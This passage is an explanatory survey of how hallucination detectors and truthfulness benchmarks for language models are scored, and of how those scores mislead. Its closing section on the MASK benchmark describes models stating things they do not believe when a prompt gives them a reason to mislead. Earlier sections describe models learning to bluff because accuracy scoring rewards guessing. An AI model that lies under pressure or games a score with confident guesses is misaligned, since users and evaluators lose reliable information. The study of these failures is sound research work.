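| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |

The fine-tuned Qwen found all 20 errors, but someone would have to read 272 flagged reviews to find them. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.3%. With so few errors, chance could explain the difference between 17 and 20 found, but not the difference between three false alarms and 252.

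A stricter threshold probably wouldn't close the gap. If the untuned Qwen's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 85% of the errors would still flag about 13% of the correct reviews, or roughly 140. Claude flagged three correct reviews at the same catch rate, so it seems much better at telling a reviewer's mistake from a fair criticism.

In a separate test on inserted errors, Lin and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the judge and gave it the whole paper, passages found by a search, or a single passage chosen as the best evidence. Its accuracy on individual sentences changed by no more than three percentage points under any of three prompts. This suggests that once a judge has the relevant text, its ability to interpret that text matters more than how the text was selected. The test doesn't show that a judge can do without evidence, because the judge always had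 some part of the paper.

When a paper exaggerates its results, a reviewer who repeats the exaggeration can be flagged even though the paper is the source. The researchers inspected 200 flags from a larger set of reviews and found only 11 genuine errors. In one of those, a reviewer misread "maximax" as "minimax" and then accused the paper of contradicting itself. To catch that error without flagging fair criticism, a judge has to work out what the paper said and who is making each claim.

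### Judges that are sure of their mistakes

A judge's confidence is of limited help in deciding which flags to ignore. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general model gpt-6-sol and five cheaper "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability without an explanation. The 9,852 test items covered factual errors, conflicts with a source, contradictions and ignored instructions.

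On average, gpt-6-sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Discarding the verdicts below 0.9 would leave most of the mistakes. Another OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, did worse on text checked against a source, where fewer than half of its verdicts were right at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

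Judges with the same overall score can also make opposite mistakes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty texts flagged and the share of sound texts passed. On source-checked text, it was about 83% for both gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx. But gpt-6-sol flagged 28.8% of the sound texts and missed 5.9% of the faulty ones, while pplx flagged 3.2% and missed 31.5%. This makes pplx the better choice for a user who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, and it costs less than a hundredth as much.

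Confidence is more useful for deciding which verdicts need a second check. Sending the least confident 20–30% of one decision model's verdicts to another raised balanced accuracy on source-checked text by two points, to 84.6%. A false alarm that the first model issued with near certainty would never reach the second.

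## Why published detector scores can mislead

A detector can look good or poor on the same answers, depending on how researchers mark them. One simple detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words of its answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) applied this detector to Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries. Its AUROC was 0.852 when a program marked the answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, but 0.584 when a language model marked them by their meaning.

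A detector can score well and still fail on confident errors if the test answers were marked wrongly, if most of the errors in the test are easier to detect, or if the wording of the answers gives away which ones are false. Even when the marking is sound, the score may depend on a pattern that exists in only one dataset.

### Persistent errors in a mixed total

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, and asked the methods' original authors to run the experiments to make sure the methods were set up properly. The wrong answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the methods received only the original questions. They then compared the results across the labels from their rewording test: recoverable errors ("semantic illusions"), persistent errors ("confabulations") and expressed uncertainty.

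The table shows average results for the seven methods that use some measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement between samples or a signal in the activations. In each cell, the figure before the arrow uses labels from ordinary instructions, and the figure after it uses labels from instructions that also invited the models to say "I don't know".

| | Share of all errors | Average suspicion score | Errors missed | Flagged errors corrected |
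|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36% → 4% | 0.54 → 0.42 | 34% → 50% | 4% → 2% |
| Recoverable | 62% → 64% | 0.43 → 0.42 | 36% → 36% | 30% → 30% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% → 32% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 23% → 31% | 0% → 0.4% |

The invitation changed the labels but not the questions given to the detectors. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained after it. Weighted by group size, the overall miss rate is about 35% with either set of labels, so reporting only the total would hide the difference. Because the remaining persistent errors make up 4% of all errors, a detector could miss them all and still catch the other 96%.

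The detectors gave their highest scores to the expressed-uncertainty group. Kim and colleagues are only partly right to treat this as a failure on the grounds that a hedge already warns the user. One hedge under any condition is enough for the label, so the answer that the detector scored may have been a false statement with no hedge, which it should flag. More usefully, the result shows that these detectors do best on questions where the model would hedge if prompted to. Adding a line to the prompt might give the user much of the same warning.

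The figure of one half is also an average over very different methods. Their miss rates had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some must have missed far fewer of these errors than others. The miss rates can't show which methods are worth using, because the study doesn't report how often each method flagged right answers, and a method that flagged every answer would miss no errors. Both models were small, and all the questions were short and factual.

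The methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 2–4% of the persistent ones. Some of this gap follows from the labels. An error is recoverable if the model can produce the right answer, so any method that makes the model answer again may correct it. Methods that supply outside knowledge don't depend on the model being able to produce the answer on its own. They corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, more than any other group, but they also did better on recoverable ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often don't supply the fact the model lacks.

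Results also depended on where a detector gets its signal. Methods that use activations found a larger share of the persistent errors than of the recoverable ones, regardless of how many paraphrases the researchers used to label the errors. Methods based on the wording of the answer were the worst at finding persistent errors and the best at finding expressed uncertainty. This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that probes hold up better on confident errors than certainty scores do. But each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group, so a single good or bad method could have changed the ranking.

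### Refusals that count as errors

Most papers report a single overall score, partly because they don't agree on what a detector should find. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% treated a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 40% as any factual error, whether or not the model sounded sure. The rest covered answers that depart from a source document or contradict themselves. Only about a quarter of the 91 papers acknowledged a difference between hallucination and uncertainty.

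Researchers seem to know that the difference between hallucination and uncertainty matters. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said the two should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and people who care about definitions may have been more willing to reply.

Even the more careful grading by Janiak and colleagues mixes knowledge gaps with confident errors, because it counts a refusal as a hallucination. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions when the prompt contained five worked examples. Those refusals made up 27% of the responses counted as wrong.

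A rule that flagged only refusals would therefore catch 27% of the "errors" and raise no false alarms. For a rule that only flags or passes, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of right answers it passes. This rule would score (0.27 + 1)/2, or 0.64, even though it can't find false statements. Semantic entropy scored 0.74 on the same test. Nobody can tell from that score how much of it came from refusals, which a user can recognise without a detector.

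### False answers that someone else wrote

To test a detector on a model's own errors, researchers have to let the model answer and then find out which answers are wrong. It is quicker to give the model ready-made answers, some true and some false, and record its activations while it processes them, which researchers call teacher forcing. *HaluEval*, a widely used benchmark, uses ready-made answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write the false ones and kept those that seemed hardest to spot.

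Supplied answers can contain clues that have nothing to do with truth. If the question is where Edda Marlow, the invented composer from Selkirk, was born, the true answer might be "Selkirk", copied from a reference list, and the false one "Edda Marlow was born in the historic city of Edinburgh", written by ChatGPT. A program that counts words could separate many such pairs without any information about composers. A probe trained on them might also rely on length or style, since activations reflect these features too.

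In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such clues in six datasets. They tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on eleven other open models. As a control, they measured the word overlap between a false answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. This control uses no activations, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

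The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control uses the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. If the true answers in a test are the reference answers themselves, they match perfectly, and a false answer scores lower because it uses different words. The control shows that true and false answers differ in wording, but not that a detector could recognise the false ones without the reference. Whether each HaluEval prompt contains both the true and the false answer depends on how researchers use the benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say it does, which would make the test even easier, but *aiXamine* (2025) describes a version in which each prompt contains only one of them.

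A second experiment is more convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had built a probe, DRIFT, which uses the changes in activations between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when they let the model write its own answers to the same questions. The fall shows that the first score did not indicate how well the probe would work on answers the model had written. It doesn't measure the effect of the clues alone, because the two tests also contain different errors.

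Not every detector benefits from supplied answers. On HaluEval, most methods scored close to 0.5, including SAPLMA, the classifier Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely generated, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91 and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. On RAGTruth, where models answer from documents, the same two probes did slightly worse than guessing. The study's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but its results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. For HaluBench, the word-overlap control scores 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear whether that test is free of clues. The conclusion that test design explains much of the field's progress may be right, but the study's evidence is strongest for HaluEval and for one probe.

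Supplied answers also leave out the errors that are hardest to detect. Suppose a model puts 0.9 on Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, and a test writer supplies "Miami" as the false answer. The model gives Miami a very low probability, so even a simple detector will flag it. That success doesn't show whether the detector would flag "Chicago", the false answer that users of this model would see.

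### True answers that hedge

People wrote both the true and the false answers in TruthfulQA. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the answers still contain a clue to whether they are true or false.

Marín used a text encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier trained on the lists for 817 pairs of answers separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.731, without access to the activations of any model that had answered the questions. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA averaged 0.71 on TruthfulQA across twelve models, although it reached 0.87 on one of them. The two set-ups differ, but a probe that scores close to 0.7 may have learned little beyond what can be learned from the text alone.

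The clue is probably style, since the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones. Marín also found that the false answers were closer in meaning to the questions than the true ones, the opposite of what one would expect if false content drifted off the subject. Longer answers include extra material, which moves them further from the question.

To test the explanation, Marín used a simpler measure that should be less able to pick up style. It takes the average direction from question to answer in a set of verified answers, and checks how well a new answer follows it. On questions held back from the calibration, this scored 0.535, with a confidence interval from 0.473 to 0.600, so it may have been no better than guessing. But because this is a different and weaker method than the classifier, the fall from 0.731 to 0.535 doesn't measure how much style contributed.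 A direct test would be to rewrite the answers so that true and false ones match in length and tone, and then run the original classifier again.

If the explanation is right, a detector that learned this clue would do especially badly on confident errors. It would rate long, hedged answers as reliable and flag short, definite ones. It would flag "Honolulu" as readily as "Chicago", and it would miss a false answer with a few careful phrases around it.

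A detector's score can depend heavily on where the false answers came from. Marín's own method scored 0.958 on 142 false answers written for the study to represent invented terms, institutions and mechanisms, but only 0.581 to 0.695 on three sets that other researchers had collected and people had annotated. On HaluEval, it scored 0.68 to 0.99 within a single part of the benchmark, but 0.38 when Marín calibrated it on the dialogue part and applied it to the questions. ChatGPT fabricated HaluEval's false answers on request, and the way it does so apparently differs even between two parts of the same benchmark, so these answers are a poor model of errors that arise by accident.

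### Correct answers marked as wrong

Tests on a model's own answers avoid these clues, but someone then has to mark the answers. Many studies use a program called ROUGE-L, which researchers first developed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that sequence has L words, the answer m words and the reference n words, then

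score = 2L / (m + n).

A common rule counts an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3. Janiak and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. A model replied in a 12-word sentence that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it came out in 1813. The reference answer was "1813", so the score is 2 × 1/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and the program marks the answer as wrong. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of more than five words fails. The rule can also pass a wrong answer. When the right answer was "24 episodes" and the model said "23 episodes", one of the two words matched, which gives a score of 0.5.

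In a made-up example of this effect, a crude detector flags every long answer in a set of ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| Answers | Flagged by the detector | Marked by word overlap as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 short and right | No | Right |
| 3 long and right | Yes | Wrong |
| 2 long and wrong | Yes | Wrong |
| 2 short and wrong, such as "Chicago" | No | Wrong |

The detector flags two of the four actual errors and three of the six right answers. Because it flags half of each group, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. But the marking program wrongly labels the three flagged right answers as errors, which brings its total to seven errors and three right answers. By those labels, the detector catches five of the seven errors and raises no false alarms, so its AUROC is 0.86. Under either set of labels, it misses the two short errors, which a model might have stated with complete confidence.

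Janiak and colleagues used answer length as a detector for Mistral's errors on the search queries. When they marked answers by word overlap, length scored 0.934, higher than semantic entropy and every other established method they tried. When GPT-4o-mini marked the answers by meaning, length fell to 0.634 and semantic entropy led with 0.729. Word overlap marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% correct. At least a third of the "errors" that the detectors were supposed to find under word overlap were therefore answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct.

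In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, the AUROC under word-overlap marking had risen from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition didn't change whether any answer was true.

Length is still a somewhat useful clue, though. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the marker, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and length alone usually scored between 0.6 and 0.75. But a detector that depends on length will miss short false answers, and several of the more elaborate detectors seem to depend on it heavily. EigenScore, which compares activations across sampled answers, had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

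How much word overlap inflates a detector's score depends on how long the model's answers are. Llama's answers were often short, particularly when five worked examples showed it the expected format. With those examples, the two ways of marking gave Llama nearly the same accuracy on the search queries (28.1% and 29.2%), and the perplexity detector's average AUROC was 0.78 with both. On TriviaQA, for Llama without worked examples, semantic entropy scored higher with GPT-4o-mini as the marker (0.83) than with word overlap (0.77). So not every older result based on word overlap is inflated, and a reader needs to know how long the answers were to judge one.

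Marking by a language model has errors of its own. Janiak and colleagues had three people check each of 200 Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which GPT-4o-mini and a word-overlap measure disagreed. People agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's "wrong" marks, but with only 40% of those from word overlap. Both figures would probably be higher for ordinary answers, because the sample concentrates on difficult cases. Still, if the marking model has learned the same falsehood as the model it marks, it will pass the error as correct, and a detector that flags the error will be counted as raising a false alarm. This happens mainly with widespread falsehoods, which models often repeat with confidence.

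### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

A detector can also score well on correctly labelled answers without detecting errors, if errors are more common in some part of the dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found this in RAGTruth, as they report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth's answers come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. An error in this dataset is a statement that the supplied material doesn't support.

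ReDeEP, the leading method at the time, estimates how much a model draws on the supplied material and how much on its own weights. For Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.73 or 0.75 on the whole dataset, depending on the version. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that ignores the answer and flags every business description while passing everything else. That rule scored 0.71.

The rule works because Llama-2-7B made far more mistakes in business descriptions than in its other answers. The published results imply that 82% of the descriptions in the test contained an error, compared with about 34% of the other answers. If the three tasks are equally large, the rule catches 54% of the errors and leaves 88% of the right answers unflagged. The average of those two figures is 71%, which matches the reported score.

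Within each task, ReDeEP did much worse. The version that scored 0.73 overall reached 0.64 on the questions, 0.58 on the summaries and 0.40 on the business descriptions. The overall score can be higher than all three because it also compares answers from different tasks. When a faulty description is paired with a sound summary, for example, a detector can get the pair right by giving all descriptions higher scores. This is easy to do from activations because the descriptions come with data in a special format. A simple probe on the activations could tell which answers belonged to that task without a mistake.

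A detector that had learned only the format would fail on data without it. Dubanowska and colleagues tested five methods trained or tuned on RAGTruth on answers about SQuAD passages, and all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. One of them, an ordinary linear probe, had scored 0.80 on RAGTruth, higher than ReDeEP. ReDeEP has no training stage in the usual sense, but its settings need tuning. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

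Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compare any new detector with a naive rule and a simple probe, and tune it on one dataset and test it on another. They don't claim that a general detector is impossible. Their study covers a few small models and errors judged against a supplied text, not errors in facts that a model recalls from its weights. They also ran most of the transfer tests on the layer that had worked best on RAGTruth, and another layer might have transferred better.

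Results are more mixed when detectors are tested on other data. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluEval, it scored 0.73 on HaluBench. When they trained it on HaluBench, it scored 0.56 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did almost as well on text from other models, and those of Simhi and colleagues did almost as well on errors that followed a new kind of introduction to the question. In both of these cases, the kind of task stayed the same and only the source of the text or the introduction changed. Changing the task seems to lower scores more, possibly because it changes both the errors and the clues that come with them.

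## Scoring models for truthfulness

Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, so how a benchmark scores answers affects how later models behave. If "I don't know" earns no points, models learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still make false statements after later training stages, which are often meant to reduce these errors.

### When a guess pays

The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, has a higher average score than abstaining.

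Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams, answering "September 30" when they know only that the date is in autumn. They describe two models that are alike except that Model A signals uncertainty where Model B guesses. Suppose each can answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing, and a quarter of Model B's 40 guesses are right. Model B then has higher accuracy, 70% against 60%, although it makes 30 false statements and Model A makes none.

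A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the order. Under a rule that Kalai and colleagues discuss, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs one point at a threshold of 0.5, three points at 0.75 and nine at 0.9.

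Some benchmarks instead use F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. The table shows each score for the two models.

| Score | Model A (60 right, 40 declined) | Model B (70 right, 30 wrong) | A guess pays if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 70 | Above zero |
| F1 | 75 | 70 | Above half the model's current F1 |
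| Penalty of one-third of a point | 60 | 60 | Above 25% |
| Penalty of one point | 60 | 40 | Above 50% |
| Penalty of three points | 60 | −20 | Above 75% |

F1 penalizes guessing less than it appears to. A model can expect to raise its F1 by giving any answer whose chance of being right is more than half its current score. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, an answer that is more likely right than wrong always helps. A weak model also gains from much less likely guesses. With an F1 of 30%, it gains from any answer with more than a 15% chance of being right.

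Penalties work only as well as the model estimates p, the probability that its answer is correct. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose three points. The penalty doesn't help the model detect this confident error. It mainly discourages guesses that the model already rates as uncertain.

A better score on a single scale also doesn't show whether a model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more cautious. Comparing accuracy with attempted accuracy, as Yona and colleagues do for SimpleQA Verified, helps separate the two, because extra caution alone can raise attempted accuracy but not accuracy. They ask researchers to plot the whole trade-off between right answers and errors, and to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate. They also want tests for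 side effects, since a model trained to decline obscure questions may become evasive about well-known facts.

### Accuracy, "hallucination rate" and index

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer without search and are instructed to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong.

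Another language model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. An answer that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

If c answers are right, i are wrong, m are partly right and a are not attempted, out of N questions, the three main scores are:

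- *Accuracy* = c/N
- *Hallucination rate* = i/(i + m + a)
- *Omniscience Index* = 100 × (c − i)/N

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The "hallucination rate" leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it isn't the share of a model's statements that are false.

Two models from the 2025 launch show how far the scores can diverge. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

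| Out of 100 questions | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 16 |
| Wrong | 49 | 22 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 12 | 62 |
| Index | −10 | −6 |
| Share right among the right and wrong answers | 44% | 42% |

GPT-5 scores better on accuracy, and Haiku scores better on the other two measures. But their definite answers are about equally unreliable. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, and it had many more of those than GPT-5.

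A model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a rare case, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. A model can also have a high index despite guessing often. By the time Artificial Analysis had tested 40 models, Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hallucination rate of 88%, led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

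The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If a new version correctly answers 20 of the questions that the old one declined, with no other changes, the rate becomes 10/30, or 33%. The model makes the same 10 errors, but the denominator includes fewer abstentions.

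Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* partly does this. In version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. With these weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from an extra guess if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. For a model with 20% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate, the threshold is about 42%. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions on which a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one.

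### The figures in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out some that had become too easy. Most models' index scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new questions, not to worse models.

The lowest hallucination rates on the new version are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In posts about its test results, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

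These rates don't rank the models by how useful their answers are. Opus 5.5 has a net score (the new name for the index) of 48. Together with its hallucination rate, that implies about 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 59 and 5 for Carbon. Opus is better if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon is better if the penalty for each is more than about half a point. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

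Even a model that knows little can have a very low rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported that the lowest rate on the earlier version of the benchmark was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B.

Hallucination rates from different sources may not measure the same thing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later changed it. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, the same model had a rate of 51%. Both figures could be accurate, because a company might count errors among all the claims in ordinary conversations, most of them easy, while Artificial Analysis counts them only among questions the model didn't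 answer correctly.

Several developers have cut their models' rates since the benchmark appeared. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring shapes how models behave, but it doesn't prove it, since the newer models differ in many other ways.

### Adding what the model knows

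None of these scores shows whether a model held the facts it got wrong. A wrong answer counts the same in the hallucination rate whether it comes from a knowledge gap or is an error despite knowledge. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from earlier research that sorts questions first by whether the model knows the answer, and then by whether it answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused. The table applies the six resulting categories to two invented models.

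| Out of 100 questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Known, answered wrongly | 0 | 30 |
| Known, refused | 0 | 30 |
| Unknown, answered correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown, answered wrongly | 30 | 0 |
| Unknown, refused | 30 | 0 |

Models X and Y both have 40% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 50% and an index of 10. But Model X gives every answer it has stored and guesses on half of the other questions, while Model Y has stored all 100 answers and fails to give 60 of them. Model X needs to store more facts or abstain more often, and Model Y needs better recall.

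Dong and colleagues use two scores that separate models like X and Y. Precision is the share of known questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that it either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and refuses to answer. Model X has a precision of 100% and a truthfulness of 70%, while Model Y has 40% for both.

This measure of "truthfulness" penalizes a right answer to a question in the unknown group as much as a wrong one, so it differs from the share of statements that are true. Penalizing a right answer makes sense if it was a lucky guess, but not if the test for knowledge missed a fact that the model had stored.

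The test for knowledge is lenient in one respect. Dong and colleagues sample six answers, each after a different worked example, and count the fact as known if at least one is right. Simhi and colleagues also used six answers but required all six to be right. If a model gives the composer Edda Marlow's birthplace correctly as "Selkirk" once and wrongly as "Edinburgh" five times, Dong and colleagues would count the fact as known, while Simhi and colleagues would drop the question as unclear. Dong and colleagues justify their rule by assuming that a model that knows a fact gives it at least half the time, so the chance of missing it in all six samples is at most 1.6%. But if the model gives the fact a fifth of the time, that chance is 26%, and the low sampling temperature of 0.2 makes less likely answers even rarer.

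FAITH is a training method that tells a model, in words, whether it seems to know an answer. With Llama3-8B, it reached an average precision of 74.3% and a truthfulness of 45.7% on three question sets, compared with 71.3% and 44.0% for the best competing method. The full system also looks up passages from Wikipedia, so its scores partly reflect information from outside the model's weights.

The published scores suggest that almost none of the truthfulness came from refusals. If a model never refuses an unknown question, its truthfulness equals its precision multiplied by the share of questions it knows. Three versions of the method without retrieval fit this pattern closely on Mistral-7B, where each version's truthfulness was almost exactly 70% of its precision on TriviaQA, 62% on a science set and 50% on Natural Questions.

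The training reward may explain why. It adds one point for a right answer to a score based on the model's earlier samples for the same question, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer would. The method therefore has the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues find in accuracy, even though its evaluation gives credit for refusing.

### Questions chosen to be unanswerable

Another approach is to choose questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer, which avoids testing each fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) collects 3,000 such questions, 750 in each of four groups. The first group covers made-up people, places and works, the second covers events after a model's training data ended, and the third covers real but very obscure facts. In the fourth, the model receives a document with one value blacked out and has to supply that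 value.

A program labels each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong answer. It then calculates three scores:

- *Restraint*: the share of responses that abstain or hedge.
- *Hallucination resistance*: the share of responses that are not unhedged wrong answers.
- *Calibration*: how closely the confidence that the model states afterwards matches the share of its unhedged answers that are right.

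The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) is an average of these, weighted 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The table shows five of the 14 models in the main analysis, all tested without extended reasoning.

| | Restraint | Hallucination resistance | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
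| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. Haiku declined to answer more often than Sonnet, but when it did answer, its confidence predicted much less reliably whether it was right. GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined to answer, yet its calibration was the second best of the 14 models.

Models that were cautious about one kind of question weren't always cautious about another. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the invented subjects but eleventh on the blacked-out documents, while Nova Pro ranked tenth and first. When the researchers put the missing values back into the documents, the models found them almost every time, so an inability to read the documents doesn't explain why they held back.

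EHQ has the opposite bias to accuracy. Calibration aside, an abstention or a hedge earns 0.75 points, an unhedged right answer 0.45 and an unhedged wrong answer 0. A model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores lower for stating it plainly than for hedging or abstaining. This can't happen with the invented subjects or the blacked-out documents, where no right answer is possible, but 23.6% of the responses about obscure facts were right and unhedged. A model that declined 2,999 questions and answered one correctly with full confidence would score almost exactly 1.

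Şenol and colleagues call the weights a value judgement and say that the measure doesn't show what a model knows internally. They only expect the obscure facts to be hard for a model to recall, so a model that gives an unhedged wrong answer about one of them could still know the right answer.

The labels and the stated confidence add further uncertainty. Two people who labelled a sample of 560 responses disagreed on only 25, but the program's labels showed larger differences between models than human labels did. The researchers told the models to state a confidence of 0 after declining to answer, but they did so after only 7–80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some stated 0.95 or more, perhaps as a rating of the decision to decline, so Şenol and colleagues left abstentions out of the calibration score.

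### Truthful and honest

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model can be one without the other, as four possible answers about Obama's birthplace show.

| The model holds | The model states | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | Honolulu | Yes | Yes |
| Honolulu | Chicago, because the prompt gives it a reason to mislead | No | No |
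| Chicago | Chicago | No | Yes |
| Chicago | Honolulu, because the prompt tells it to | Yes | No |

Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal and colleagues designed *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it holds to be true. They then give it a prompt with a reason to state something else, such as a role that requires it to defend an employer. They measure honesty by comparing the two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

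A model can contradict itself without lying. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when told to be accurate, an instruction that gave it no reason to deceive. In a test like MASK, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie, so lying is a more likely explanation. But a long prompt can also disrupt recall, as happened when Simhi and colleagues placed stories before their questions. A control prompt of the same length and style, but with no reason to lie, would show how many of the contradictions are failures of recall.

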